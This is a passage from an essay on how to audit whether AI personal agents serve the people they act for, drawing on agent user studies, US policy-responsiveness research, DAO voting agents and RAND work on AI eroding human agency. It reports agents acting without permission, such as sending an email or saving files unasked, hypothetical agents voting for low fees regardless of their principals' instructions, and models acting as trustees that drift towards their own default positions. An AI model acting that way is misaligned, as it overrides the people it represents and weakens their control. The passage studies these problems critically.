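*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) found a different problem in a small experiment with an agent that did act. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send email. They gave it five everyday tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning two days of work, and checking an assignment before submission. After each task, they rated on a five-point scale how successful the agent had been and how much they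 wanted it to ask before acting.

The wish to be asked averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks, including the assignment check, which the experimenters had classed as having the highest stakes. This may be because a student could still inspect the assignment before submitting it, whereas the email had already gone. All 20 participants complained that OpenClaw had sent the email without a preview or confirmation, though most thought it was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

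"Without permission" needs qualifying, because the task was to have the agent draft and send an email. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still wanted a check first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." The student had authorised sending an email but wanted to approve the wording separately. An evaluator reading the log would find an instruction and an action that matched it.

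The email also received the lowest score for success, 3.70, while the other tasks scored between 4.30 and 4.80, so some of the regret may have been about quality. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, using a test account and a version of OpenClaw that didn't show drafts, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often people regret delegating or whether they would get used to it. It does show that people can give very different answers to "Did it do a good job?" and "Should it have asked you first?" about the same action.

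This happens outside messages too. In the planning task, OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, and 8 of the 20 students were surprised to find the file. They liked the schedule, so asking only about the result would not have revealed their objection. Similarly, a shopping agent might find a good price but open a store account in the buyer's name to get it.

### Trusting an agent you helped to make

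Letting people shape their agents might avoid such surprises. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey about their home, values and personality. In an interview, the person corrected the description and then answered three questions about household energy, such as whether poorer households should get a cheaper tariff. The agent answered the same questions. If its answer was far from the person's, the description was updated with the person's comments and the agent tried again.

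Ten of the 12 later agreed strongly that their agent represented their preferences well. In the same survey, they answered questions about new situations, which Fell put to the agents separately. The participants never saw how the two sets of answers compared. The match between a person's answers and their agent's ranged from complete to almost none, and it was best on questions where most people gave the same answer. Several people chose a neutral answer, but no agent did. The agents were too favourable towards a proposal to slow down electric car charging when there is little renewable power. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides, the agent supported the idea. The people who objected were worried about needing the car in a hurry. Nobody had discussed car charging in the interviews, so the agents relied on general principles.

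Fell offers several reasons for the participants' confidence. They had judged their agents by a few answers, and any bad answers had usually been improved while they watched. People tend to see themselves in flattering general descriptions, and they like things they have helped to make. Some participants also shifted their views towards their agent's. One man opposed automated control of his appliances until he read his agent's answer, then decided that he really disliked control by somebody else.

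That may have been a real improvement in his thinking. Fell stresses that people have few settled opinions on such unfamiliar topics, so a participant's second set of answers is not a stable standard for judging the agent. With 12 people and one model, the study also provides little evidence of how common overtrust is. But if the agents' lean on car charging held more widely, it would be a shared error, and no participant could have noticed it by looking at her own agent. An agent can score highly on "My agent represents me well" and still make poor decisions on everything the person has not yet seen.

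### Wording and timing the questions

An endorsement survey should therefore cover individual decisions, with separate questions about the result and the authorisation. Suppose investigators sample 200 decisions. In 150 cases the principal likes the result and doesn't mind that the agent went ahead without asking. In 30 she likes the result but wishes the agent had asked, in 12 she dislikes the result but had been happy to leave the choice to the agent, and in 8 she objects to both. She approves of the result in 90% of cases (180 of 200), the authorisation in 81% (162 of 200), and both in 75%. "Do you approve of what your agent did?" could produce any of these figures, depending on how people understood it. If the company then made its agents ask permission more often, the approval rate from that question might rise even though the results were no better.

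Authorisation covers both whether the principal gave permission and whether she wishes the agent had checked with her. Investigators can look up the first in the records, but they have to ask her about the second, and the students' emails show that the answers can differ. It would also help to tell her what she could lose by checking. Someone who wants to confirm every purchase may change her mind if she learns that people who do so miss a tenth of the discounts, or she may decide that confirming is still worth it.

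Investigators should ask the principal about the result twice, first soon after the decision, while she still remembers what she wanted, and again once she knows how it turned out. The right delay depends on the decision. A few days may be enough for a message to a friend, but a phone contract needs at least one full bill and a washing machine needs months of use. Investigators should fix both dates in advance, so that nobody can choose the most flattering moment, and compare the two answers for each decision. They also need to follow up with people who don't reply the second time. If a principal's answer changes, she may have learned something or her preferences may have shifted, and telling these apart requires a holdout group.

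Investigators should sample decisions at random from the agent's complete log. If people choose which decisions to rate, they will leave out everything they never noticed, including automatic renewals, offers the agent turned down and searches it ended early. To judge these, the principal has to see the alternatives she missed. In Project Deal, the parallel markets supplied those alternatives, but elsewhere investigators must choose them, and their choice can change the result. Almost any purchase looks bad next to the best offer anyone could find with a month of hindsight. A fairer comparison is the runner-up among the offers available at the time, chosen by a rule the investigators set beforehand.

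For a small part of the sample, the principal should make her own choice before she sees the agent's. Otherwise she may talk herself into agreeing with it, as some of Fell's participants did. This won't work for every decision, because it asks a lot of people who got an agent to avoid making such choices. She should also be able to say that she has no preference, because forcing her to choose would create agreement or disagreement where she has no opinion. Some respondents will approve of whatever they are shown, so investigators have to measure this and correct for it.

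Careful questions would still do little to reveal the harm to Claude users who came to believe in conspiracies. They liked the conversations, most went on believing, and many would probably have given the same answer if asked again a month later. Detecting that kind of harm requires evidence from outside the person's own account. For a user who believed she was being followed, that means checking whether anyone was following her.

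## Comparing outcomes with opinion surveys: American policy from 1981 to 2002

Opinion surveys are a benchmark for outcomes that doesn't depend on how people rate whoever acts for them. For decades, political scientists have compared survey results with the decisions of elected representatives, who, like personal agents, do much that the people they represent never see. Several older American studies found that federal policy agreed with majority opinion about two-thirds of the time. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page asked whether majority opinion was the reason for this agreement.

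The data came from 1,779 national survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. Gilens estimated support for each change at different income levels. The median income represented average citizens, and the 90th percentile represented economic elites. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so these "elites" were affluent rather than very rich.

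Gilens and his assistants also recorded which powerful lobbying groups and industries supported or opposed each change, and combined their positions into a single score. They then searched news reports and government records to find out whether each change happened within four years, and about a third did.

### Agreement without influence

Suppose surveys cover 100 proposals, and a middle-income group and a richer group agree on 90 of them. Policy always follows the richer group. The middle-income group gets what it wants 90% of the time, which is high congruence, but it has no influence. If only the middle-income group had changed its mind about those 90 proposals, it would have lost on all 100.

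The 90 agreements would look the same if policy followed the middle group instead. Only the ten disagreements can show who has influence, and ten is a small sample. If the middle group had won five of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would run from 19% to 81%.

Gilens and Page used regression, which can also use differences in degree, such as when 80% of one group and 60% of another support a proposal. They ran it for each group alone and then for all three together. The combined regression estimates how the chance of a policy change varies with one group's opinion while the others' opinions stay fixed. A larger coefficient means a stronger link between a group's opinion and policy.

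| Whose position | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the other two included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences seem to have a large effect on policy when they are the only ones in the model, but their coefficient falls almost to zero when the other two groups are added. If the other groups are neutral, a proposal has about a 30% predicted chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens support it. When support among the affluent rises from one in five to four in five, the predicted chance rises from 18% to 45%.

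Average citizens often got the policies they wanted, but mostly because affluent people wanted them too, which Gilens and Page called "democracy by coincidence". Comparing policy only with average opinion would not have shown this.

### How firm is an estimate near zero?

Across the 1,779 questions, the opinions of median and affluent citizens had a correlation of 0.94, where the maximum is 1. Some of this correlation comes from errors that affect both groups in the same survey, such as wording that makes a proposal sound attractive to everyone. Gilens and Page estimated these errors from sets of similar questions and corrected for them, which reduced the correlation to 0.78. Without this correction, an ordinary regression gave results they considered implausible.

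Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tested whether the method could recover the right answer from simulated data with the same correlations as the original data. When he gave average citizens a true coefficient of 0.4, more than half the coefficient for the affluent, the method estimated it as near zero in over 20% of trials. He calculated that the published result was only about 2.5 times as likely if the true value was 0.03, meaning near-zero influence, as it was if the true value was 0.41, meaning substantial influence. Gilens has disputed Bashir's critique. Even if Bashir is right, his simulations show only that the method could easily have missed average citizens' influence, not that they had any.

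The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, even with all three groups included. Bashir found that the model still predicted almost the same number of policy changes when he swapped the coefficients for average and affluent citizens.

Counting wins and losses avoids the regression but not the measurement errors. Suppose that, in the example of the 100 proposals, policy always follows the middle group, and the survey gets that group's majority wrong on 10% of questions and the richer group's right every time. (A survey of 300 people will get the majority wrong about 15% of the time if the true split is 53 to 47.) Of the ten real disagreements, nine show up correctly as wins for the middle group. But nine of the 90 agreements now look like disagreements that the middle group lost. The middle group therefore appears to win 9 of 18 disagreements, although policy followed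 it every time.

### Who wins the disagreements

Gilens and Page wrote that average citizens "generally lose" when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), counted wins in Gilens's data and found that the rich won only 53% of their disagreements with the middle class. The two groups agreed on about 90% of the 1,779 proposals, which leaves about 180 disagreements and a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way. Bashir also found that the two groups won about equally often.

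An even split doesn't show equal influence, though, because American policy rarely changes and whoever opposes a change usually wins. Suppose that one proposal in three passes regardless of what anyone thinks. If average citizens oppose change in 105 of 180 disagreements with the affluent and support it in the other 75, they will win 70 of the first group and 25 of the second, or 53% of the total, without having any influence. Average citizens did side with the status quo more often than the affluent when the two disagreed. A better test compares how often a change happens when only average citizens want it with how often it happens when only the affluent do.

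Another objection is that groups can differ in how strongly they support proposals and still rank them in much the same order. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that policy therefore ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to get the policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns answered that this comparison covered only 5.1% of the data. He calculated that only about 20 outcomes would have been different if the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals.

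Both men could be right. Twenty outcomes is few if the question is how often people got what they wanted. But the disagreements between average and affluent citizens included taxes, trade and corporate regulation, so a handful of them could matter a lot. A small number of losses is also weak evidence of whether policy would follow average citizens if their opinions moved further from those of the affluent.

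### A trap in studying only disagreements

Because proposals on which the poor and the affluent agree reveal so little, Gilens had also analysed their disagreements in earlier work. He took the 723 proposals on which support among the poor (the 10th percentile) and the affluent differed by more than ten percentage points. On these, policy seemed to respond to the affluent and not at all to the poor. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that selecting proposals this way can produce that result by itself.

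The problem is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within two sets of data disappears or reverses when someone combines them. Suppose that a proposal's chance of passing rises by 10 points whenever support among the poor rises by 20 points. Proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do also have a better chance at any given level of support. If there are equal numbers of both kinds at 50% support, the chances look like this:

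| Support among the poor | Chance if the affluent like it more | Chance if the poor like it more | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | no such proposals | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | no such proposals | 30% | 30% |

In each of the two middle columns, support from the poor helps a proposal pass. In the last column it makes no difference, because the proposals the poor like most are mainly of a kind that is less likely to pass anyway.

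Enns simulated data in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, then applied Gilens's method. The typical estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data. When Enns allowed for the different chances of the two kinds of proposal, the estimates from the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

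Enns shows that this doesn't prove policy responded equally to both groups. He also simulated a government that ignored the poor completely, and his corrected method still found that policy responded to them, because their opinions were so similar to those of the affluent. He concludes that Gilens's data can't show whose preferences policy followed. He also thinks the 2014 study almost certainly corrected too much for survey error, and that its results depend heavily on the size of that correction.

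Enns finds that policy responded to the public as a whole about as strongly as it did to interest groups. But the opinions of the whole public and of the affluent have a correlation of 0.95, so we would expect the same result even if politicians listened only to the affluent.

It is also unclear why proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass, and whether this benefited the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting Medicare spending by $700 million. This counts as a proposal that the affluent liked more, but most of them opposed it, so a better chance of passing would hardly have benefited them.

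The evidence also lacks a good measure of what the very rich want. Gilens and Page argued that the views of the affluent were a reasonable stand-in, and that a better measure would probably show more elite influence. They pointed to a survey in which the views of the top 2% of earners were much closer to those of the top 10% than to those of the average respondent. That comparison used 13 questions and only 76 people from the top 2%. Enns rejects using the affluent as a stand-in for the very rich. In *The Party or the Purse?* (2019), Lax, Phillips and Zelizer studied 49 Senate votes and concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent, partly because it had neglected political parties.

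Average citizens often got the policies they wanted, but nobody has reliably separated their influence from that of richer people who wanted the same things. The evidence therefore doesn't establish either that average citizens have no influence or that the system works. The same problem could easily arise with personal agents. A shopping company and its customers both want parcels to arrive on time, so an agent that served only the company would still please customers in most cases. An audit would have to examine matters where their interests conflict, such as fees or sponsored products.

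### Who could settle the outcome

An auditor can ask who has the power to decide outcomes, instead of inferring influence from the outcomes themselves. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) do this for groups that include AI systems. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of actors sufficient to settle an outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

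Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They describe three ways humans can lose influence over decisions. For example, a housing co-operative might have a five-member board that decides by majority vote. If the board lets software approve all repairs under $10,000, fewer humans take part in those decisions, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. If AI agents get votes on the board, that is AI enfranchisement. If software picks three of 20 roofing firms for the board to choose from, that is AI agenda control, because the members still cast every vote but can't hire the other 17 firms.

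In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of these, since people may never learn what the AI left out. A count of who votes would not reveal it, but surveys can help if someone other than the AI writes the questions. For example, Gilens's data included proposals that Congress never seriously discussed, so a popular idea that never reached a vote could still count as a failure to give people what they wanted.

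### A popular board that people can't steer

Before any AI is involved, any three of the co-operative's five board members can settle a vote. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, which gives ten minimal decisive coalitions, all entirely human. A member's vote changes the result when the other four split two to two. If everyone votes independently and each side is equally likely, this happens 6 times in 16, or 37.5% of the time.

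Now suppose that three members let personal agents vote for them. The agents all use the same model, always vote the same way, and choose whatever keeps fees low, regardless of their principals' instructions. The rules still require three votes, so there are formally still ten minimal coalitions, but each now includes at least one agent. One consists of the three agents, six contain two agents and a human, and three contain one agent and two humans.

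Each of the two members who still vote for themselves has seen the chance of casting the deciding vote fall from 37.5% to zero. The other three can't change a result either, unless they take their votes back. The residents may still be content. If most of them want low fees and would have made the same choice on 95 of 100 proposals, a survey will show 95% congruence. Their lack of influence becomes a problem when the roof leaks and they decide they would rather pay for repairs.

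Since the three agents always vote together, we could treat them as one actor that decides everything. That matches the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to return from such a state. The AI systems would have to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be difficult. The co-operative's residents could still change its rules at their next meeting if they attend it themselves instead of sending agents.

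If each agent in the example instead followed its own principal's instructions, the three agents might still vote together most of the time because their principals agreed, but any principal could change her agent's vote by changing her mind. A count of humans and AIs in each coalition would be the same in both cases. An auditor of personal agents therefore also has to test whether each agent's vote responds to its principal, which she could do here with trial votes.

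Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track the human share of decisive coalitions over time, because each change on its own may not look alarming. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas and regular checks on whether people could take decisions back. Boudreaux adds simpler measures, including how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. These measures need careful interpretation. For example, a falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking or that the recommendations have improved.

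RAND is developing "agency audits" based on this work. The model is a proposal for what to measure and provides no evidence that humans have lost influence in any particular institution.

### What an auditor would need

To repeat Gilens and Page's comparison for personal agents, an auditor would need a list of decisions and a survey, taken before the agents acted, of what principals wanted. She would also need to know what the agents' suppliers and other powerful parties wanted, and the outcome of each decision. She should choose decisions where interests are likely to conflict before she sees the survey answers. If she chose them by the size of the measured disagreement, some of the apparent conflicts would be survey errors. To avoid the problem Enns describes, she should report separately on changes that principals favored more than suppliers did and changes that suppliers favored more.

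To study coalitions, she would need the voting rules and a record of who or what cast each vote, which model each agent used, and when a human overrode an agent. She would also need the options that an agent or platform removed before anyone saw them. Companies hold most of this information, and they may not record the removed options unless someone requires it.

Some of the assumptions would be hard to check even with complete records. The auditor has to know which parties could influence the outcome, and she may leave out an important one. In Gilens's data, 23% of the policy changes that neither average nor affluent citizens favoured still went ahead, so something other than their support was clearly influencing policy. The auditor also has to assume that people have real opinions about the decisions. That is plausible for taxes or abortion, which pollsters thought important enough to ask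 about, but less so for the thousands of minor choices an agent makes.

The survey answers may not be independent of the agents either. Gilens and Page acknowledge that elites can shape public opinion, which might help explain why elites and average citizens agreed so often. Agents that talk every day to the people they represent could shift those people's preferences in a similar way.

Finally, a coalition that could decide an outcome may never form. Even if a million customers could force a company to change its agents by leaving together, each would have to know that the others were unhappy too.

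## Comparing agents' votes with human votes: blockchain organisations and shareholders

An auditor would not need to survey principals who had already voted on the same proposals as their agents. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) come close to providing such votes. A DAO keeps its rules in programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Its members normally get votes in proportion to the tokens they hold. They decide, for example, which assets a lending service accepts as collateral or which projects get a grant, and the programs often carry out the decision automatically.

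Anyone can look up the text of a DAO proposal, how each account voted, how many tokens it used, and the result. Researchers can therefore give an agent thousands of old proposals and compare its choices with human ones. Agents may also start casting real votes in DAOs. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post by the rival project BeTrueCore, reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested in February 2026 that personal agents trained on users' past actions should vote on their behalf, partly because so few people vote.

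### What DAO-AI measured

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) had an agent vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. For each proposal, the agent received the text and options, forum comments, the votes cast so far, market data and the results of similar earlier proposals. It then chose one option and gave its reasons.

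The researchers measured agreement by tokens (*A*) and by headcount (*H*). For a single proposal with *n* voters:

*A* = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

*H* = Σ *mᵢ* / *n*

Here *wᵢ* is the number of tokens that voter *i* used, and *mᵢ* is 1 if she made the same choice as the agent and 0 otherwise. Suppose three people vote with 70, 20 and 10 tokens, and the agent sides with the two smaller holders. Then *A* is 0.30 and *H* is 0.67. Across all the proposals, both measures averaged 0.91.

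Each human voter also got a score, the share of proposals on which they chose the winning option. The agent passes the test if its average agreement, *H*, is higher than the median voter's score. But the two scores measure different things, so an agent can fail even if it always chooses the winning option. If the same 80% of people win every vote and the agent always sides with them, its *H* is 0.80 while the median voter scores 1.

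The headline comparison avoids this problem by counting how often the agent and the human voters each matched the final outcome. The agent matched it in 92.5% of cases, while people who had voted at least five times matched it in 76.6% on average. Capponi and colleagues argue that this supports using the agent as a substitute for the average voter. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and blockchains, says the study suggests that current models can already approximate the median voter.

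The size of the agent's lead over people depends on how the human votes are averaged. Suppose nine proposals get 10 unanimous votes each, and a tenth splits 1,000 other people 600 to 400. People match the outcome 96% of the time when averaged over proposals, but 63% when averaged over people. An agent that gets only the tenth proposal wrong scores 90%, so it trails people on the first average and leads on the second. In the real data, the agent led by 16 points when averaged over people, but by less than half a point when each proposal counted equally (91.2% agreement with the outcome, against 90.8% for people).

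The agent could see which option was ahead, so it might have copied the count. To test this, the researchers had it vote with only the information available when each proposal opened. It still matched 91.7% of outcomes and chose differently on only 134 proposals, so copying explains little of the result.

### An agent that always votes yes

Most proposals that reach a vote pass. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) cites an approval rate of 87% across a range of DAOs. One possible reason is that members screen, discuss and revise proposals beforehand, so weak ones may never reach a vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) sets out to test this explanation.

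Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposals pass. An agent that votes yes on all of them without reading any matches 90% of outcomes. A second agent votes yes on 855 of the 900 that pass and no on 60 of the 100 that fail, so it matches 915 outcomes, or 91.5%. The two scores are almost equal, although only the second agent can tell a popular proposal from an unpopular one.

A better score is the share of passed proposals on which the agent voted yes minus the share of failed proposals on which it voted yes. The first agent scores 100% − 100% = 0, and an agent that tossed a coin would also average 0. The second agent scores 95% − 40%, or 55 points out of a possible 100.

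Obvious cases can still inflate this score, so an auditor should also calculate it for close votes alone. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposals had close votes, of which 60 passed and 40 failed. The second agent voted yes on 42 of the 60 that passed (70%) and 20 of the 40 that failed (50%), so its score is 20 points. Its raw agreement is 62%, compared with 60% for an agent that always votes yes. With only 100 close votes, the 95% confidence interval for the score runs from about 1 to 39 points, so the auditor would need many more to draw firm conclusions about the agent.

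Capponi and colleagues examined 156 contested proposals, which they defined as those where no more than 60% of the voting power backed the winner. The agent matched the outcome of 54.2% of them, and of 58.1% of the 118 that had two options. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from chance. The researchers conclude that the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters in hard cases, but they give no score for human voters on the same proposals.

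Some of these votes may not have been close. On average, 45.3% of the voting power in this group went to the agent's choice and 37.4% to the recorded winner, which couldn't happen if the option with the most votes always won. Some proposals may have failed because too few people voted, or the vote records may be incomplete.

The agent probably did better than always voting yes. If these eight DAOs passed proposals at the 87% rate, it beat that rule by five or six percentage points. But it seems to have leaned towards approval. On two-option proposals that called for a change, it matched 99.1% of outcomes, and on the rest it matched 63.7%.

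The agent's instructions were to choose whatever would maximise the organisation's long-term growth. It had no principal, and nobody told it to vote as the members wished. Much of its agreement with them may therefore be coincidental, like the agreement between average and affluent Americans. If members came to care more about safety than growth, we'd have no reason to expect this agent to follow them.

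### Whose votes are they?

The human vote is itself a doubtful measure of what members want. Capponi and colleagues note that turnout often falls well below 10% of eligible members. On Uniswap, a token exchange, a proposal needs votes from only 4% of the voting supply, according to *Blockchain Governance* (2024). *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* found that the largest voter on a Uniswap proposal cast 46% of the votes on average between 2020 and 2022. At the minimum turnout, a voter with that share would hold less than 2% of the voting supply and could win with about one in 13 of the remaining votes.

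DL News reported that median participation fell in 2025 at every DAO it covered except Lido. But the number of votes cast rose, apparently because more people lent their tokens to delegates who vote for them. Those delegates may not share the token holders' views. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes that the voting site Tally lets people sort delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random, which does little to help them find one who shares their views.

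An auditor may therefore learn very little from a nearly unanimous vote. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found that, on average, 96.8% of participating voting power supported proposals across one family of DAOs. It suggests that in some of the smaller DAOs, such high support could reflect either strong agreement or dominance by a few large holders.

Contested proposals are the most useful for testing an agent, but they are also where a large holder can most easily change the result. DL News describes accusations that the founder of Aave, a lending service, used his tokens to swing contentious votes. On the contested proposals in DAO-AI, the agent agreed with 66.8% of voters, a fairly good match by headcount, but those voters held only 45.3% of the voting power. Headcount has its own problem, since one person can control several accounts. Neither measure includes the members who didn't vote, who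 are the most likely to want an agent.

### Agents for people who own shares through funds

Mutual funds have a similar gap, because fund managers vote the shares they hold for millions of people while knowing little about what those investors want. Some managers let investors choose from a few preset voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors opted in to a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an agent instead. The agent could learn, for example, that someone supports climate proposals except in the industry where she works, which a preset policy would miss.

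The agent would ask about her background and her views when she joined, and again from time to time. It would use open questions as well as multiple choice, so that she could explain her reasons. A model would use her answers and the text of a proposal to estimate the probability that she would support it. The fund would then weight each investor's probability by the size of their investment and add up the results.

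Suppose three people own 50%, 30% and 20% of a small fund, and their chances of supporting a resolution are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Weighted by ownership, estimated support is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.04, or 61%. If the fund first rounds each person's probability to a yes or a no, support is 50%. The proposal allows either method, so the choice to round could change the result of a vote.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues suggest checking the agents by collecting shareholders' own votes on existing proposals and testing whether a model can predict them, but they have not yet run the experiment. It would need to compare the model with simple rules, as in DAOs. If only the keenest 2% of shareholders supplied votes, the results would reveal little about everyone else, so a fund could pay a random sample of investors to read and vote on 20 proposals a year. Investors who changed their minds from one year to the next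 would be especially useful, because the fund could see whether their agents' votes changed too.

The authors also hope that agents will one day predict how an investor would vote if she had much more time and knowledge. Disagreements between the agent and the investor would then be harder to interpret, because the agent might have misread her or correctly predicted what she would think after studying the question.

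### Following people's views or serving their interests

Political theorists call a representative who votes as her constituents would a *delegate*, and one who uses her own judgement about their interests a *trustee*. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave both roles to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4o, one of the four, wrote biographies of 100 fictional Americans, and all four models then voted on behalf of these fictional people.

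As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated from 0 to 100 how well a yes or a no would serve the person. In one version they did this for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers then added up the scores:

*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + *α*³*u*₃ + *α*⁴*u*₄ + *α*⁵*u*₅

The agent votes for the option with the higher *U*. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose that, over six successive periods, voting for a carbon tax scores 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and voting against it scores 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 35. If *α* is 1, the totals are 330 for and 285 against, so the agent votes for the tax. If *α* is 0.5, they are about 77 for and 109 against, so it votes against. Whoever sets *α* can therefore decide the vote without changing any prediction about the person's life.

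The researchers also asked each model for its default position, the answer it gave when it wasn't representing anyone. On contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, a trustee focused on the long term voted for that default more often than a delegate did. The change was largest for Republicans and people on low incomes:

| Fictional voters | Delegate's votes that match the model's default | Trustee's votes that match it |
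|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

For Republicans, the trustee must have reversed at least 43% of the delegate's votes. On some issues, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food, this raised the share of Republican votes that matched expert opinion from 68% to 87%. But the models' defaults matched expert opinion on all of these issues, so we can't tell whether the trustees had reasoned well about people's interests or had just gone back to their defaults.

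Since the voters were fictional, nobody could say whether the delegates had predicted them correctly or whether the voters would have wanted a trustee. The results show how much the role can change the votes, but the change may be much larger or smaller for real people.

Whether outcomes track preferences therefore depends partly on the job people gave their agents. If a woman opposes a higher minimum wage and her agent votes for it, the agent has failed her as a delegate. An auditor judging it as a trustee would first have to find out her considered preference. People should choose the agent's role before the vote, because a company that could choose it afterwards could describe any mistake as good judgement. In DAO-AI, the agent's instructions made it a trustee for the organisation's growth, but the researchers scored it as a delegate for the voters.

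### What people tell their agents

Even a perfect delegate relies on what its principal tells it, and people may have reasons to hold back. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of two people, each with an agent that starts with a general guess about what people want. The more a person reveals, the closer her agent gets to her real preference, but revealing more takes more effort. The group decision is the average of what the two agents report. Each person wants to minimise the squared distance between that decision and her own preference, plus a penalty for her effort.

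Suppose two colleagues let agents set the temperature of their office, and the agents start from a guess of 19°C. Both colleagues want 22°C. With the cost function that Chen, Huang and Luo use in their numerical examples, each colleague reveals two-thirds of the difference between the guess and her preference, and relies on the other for the rest. Both agents report 21°C, so the office is a degree colder than either colleague wants. If one wants 22°C and the other 16°C, each reveals eight-ninths of the difference, to stop the other from pulling the temperature away. The result is 19°C, halfway between their preferences.

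When both colleagues want 22°C, an auditor who compared the result with what the agents had learned would find a perfect match at 21°C. To discover the one-degree error, she would have to ask the colleagues herself, in a way that didn't influence the decision.

The model assumes that revealing everything is infinitely burdensome, so nobody in it does. The free-riding is more interesting, and it could be worse in a large group. An investor who owns a millionth of a fund has almost no reason to explain her views to an agent, just as she has almost no reason to vote. Agents may still be worth having, since people in the model can be better off overall with them when taking part in person is burdensome enough.

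People in this model can withhold information but can't lie. An averaging rule gives them a reason to lie as well. The person who wants 22°C can get it when her colleague's agent reports 16°C by persuading her own agent that she wants 28°C. Agreement with stated preferences would then be misleading even if people had told their agents a great deal.

### Predicting one person and predicting a group

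*Augmented democracy* is the idea that software agents could help citizens take part in many more decisions than they have time for. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests how well models can predict people's choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Six models were trained on the choices of half the volunteers, then predicted those of the other half from facts such as their age, education and political leaning.

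The best model was correct about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models, from 2023 and 2024, usually beat a rule that assumes people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their side of politics. A harder test would be a rule that always picks the more popular policy, the equivalent here of always voting yes. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without one.

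Predictions about the whole group improved more. In Gudiño-Rosero's analysis, the choices of 5% of participants (about 13 people) explained around 30% of the variation in how often the full group chose each policy. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. When the analysis started with a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points. A model can be wrong about many individuals and still be useful for predicting the total, as long as its errors don't tend in the same direction.

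Even the 75% score measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with actual support. A model with a constant lean of 20 points, like that of the electricity agents, could get a perfect score and still pass a proposal that only 40% of people wanted.

The Brazilian data also come from a single election campaign, so they can show congruence but not responsiveness. If a participant changed her mind about privatisation the following year, her age and education would not reflect the change, and the model would keep predicting her old choice. Estimates for the group improved further when a model also received some of the participants' own choices. An agent with that information could follow a change of mind, as long as its principal kept telling it what she wanted.

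## Deliberative panels and simulated respondents as benchmarks

Surveys and votes show what people want given what they currently know. Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, is a way to find out what a population would think after learning about an issue and discussing it. His Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run more than 150 of these polls. They are the most direct measure of considered preferences available, though they measure the preferences of a population rather than an individual.

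### How a Deliberative Poll works

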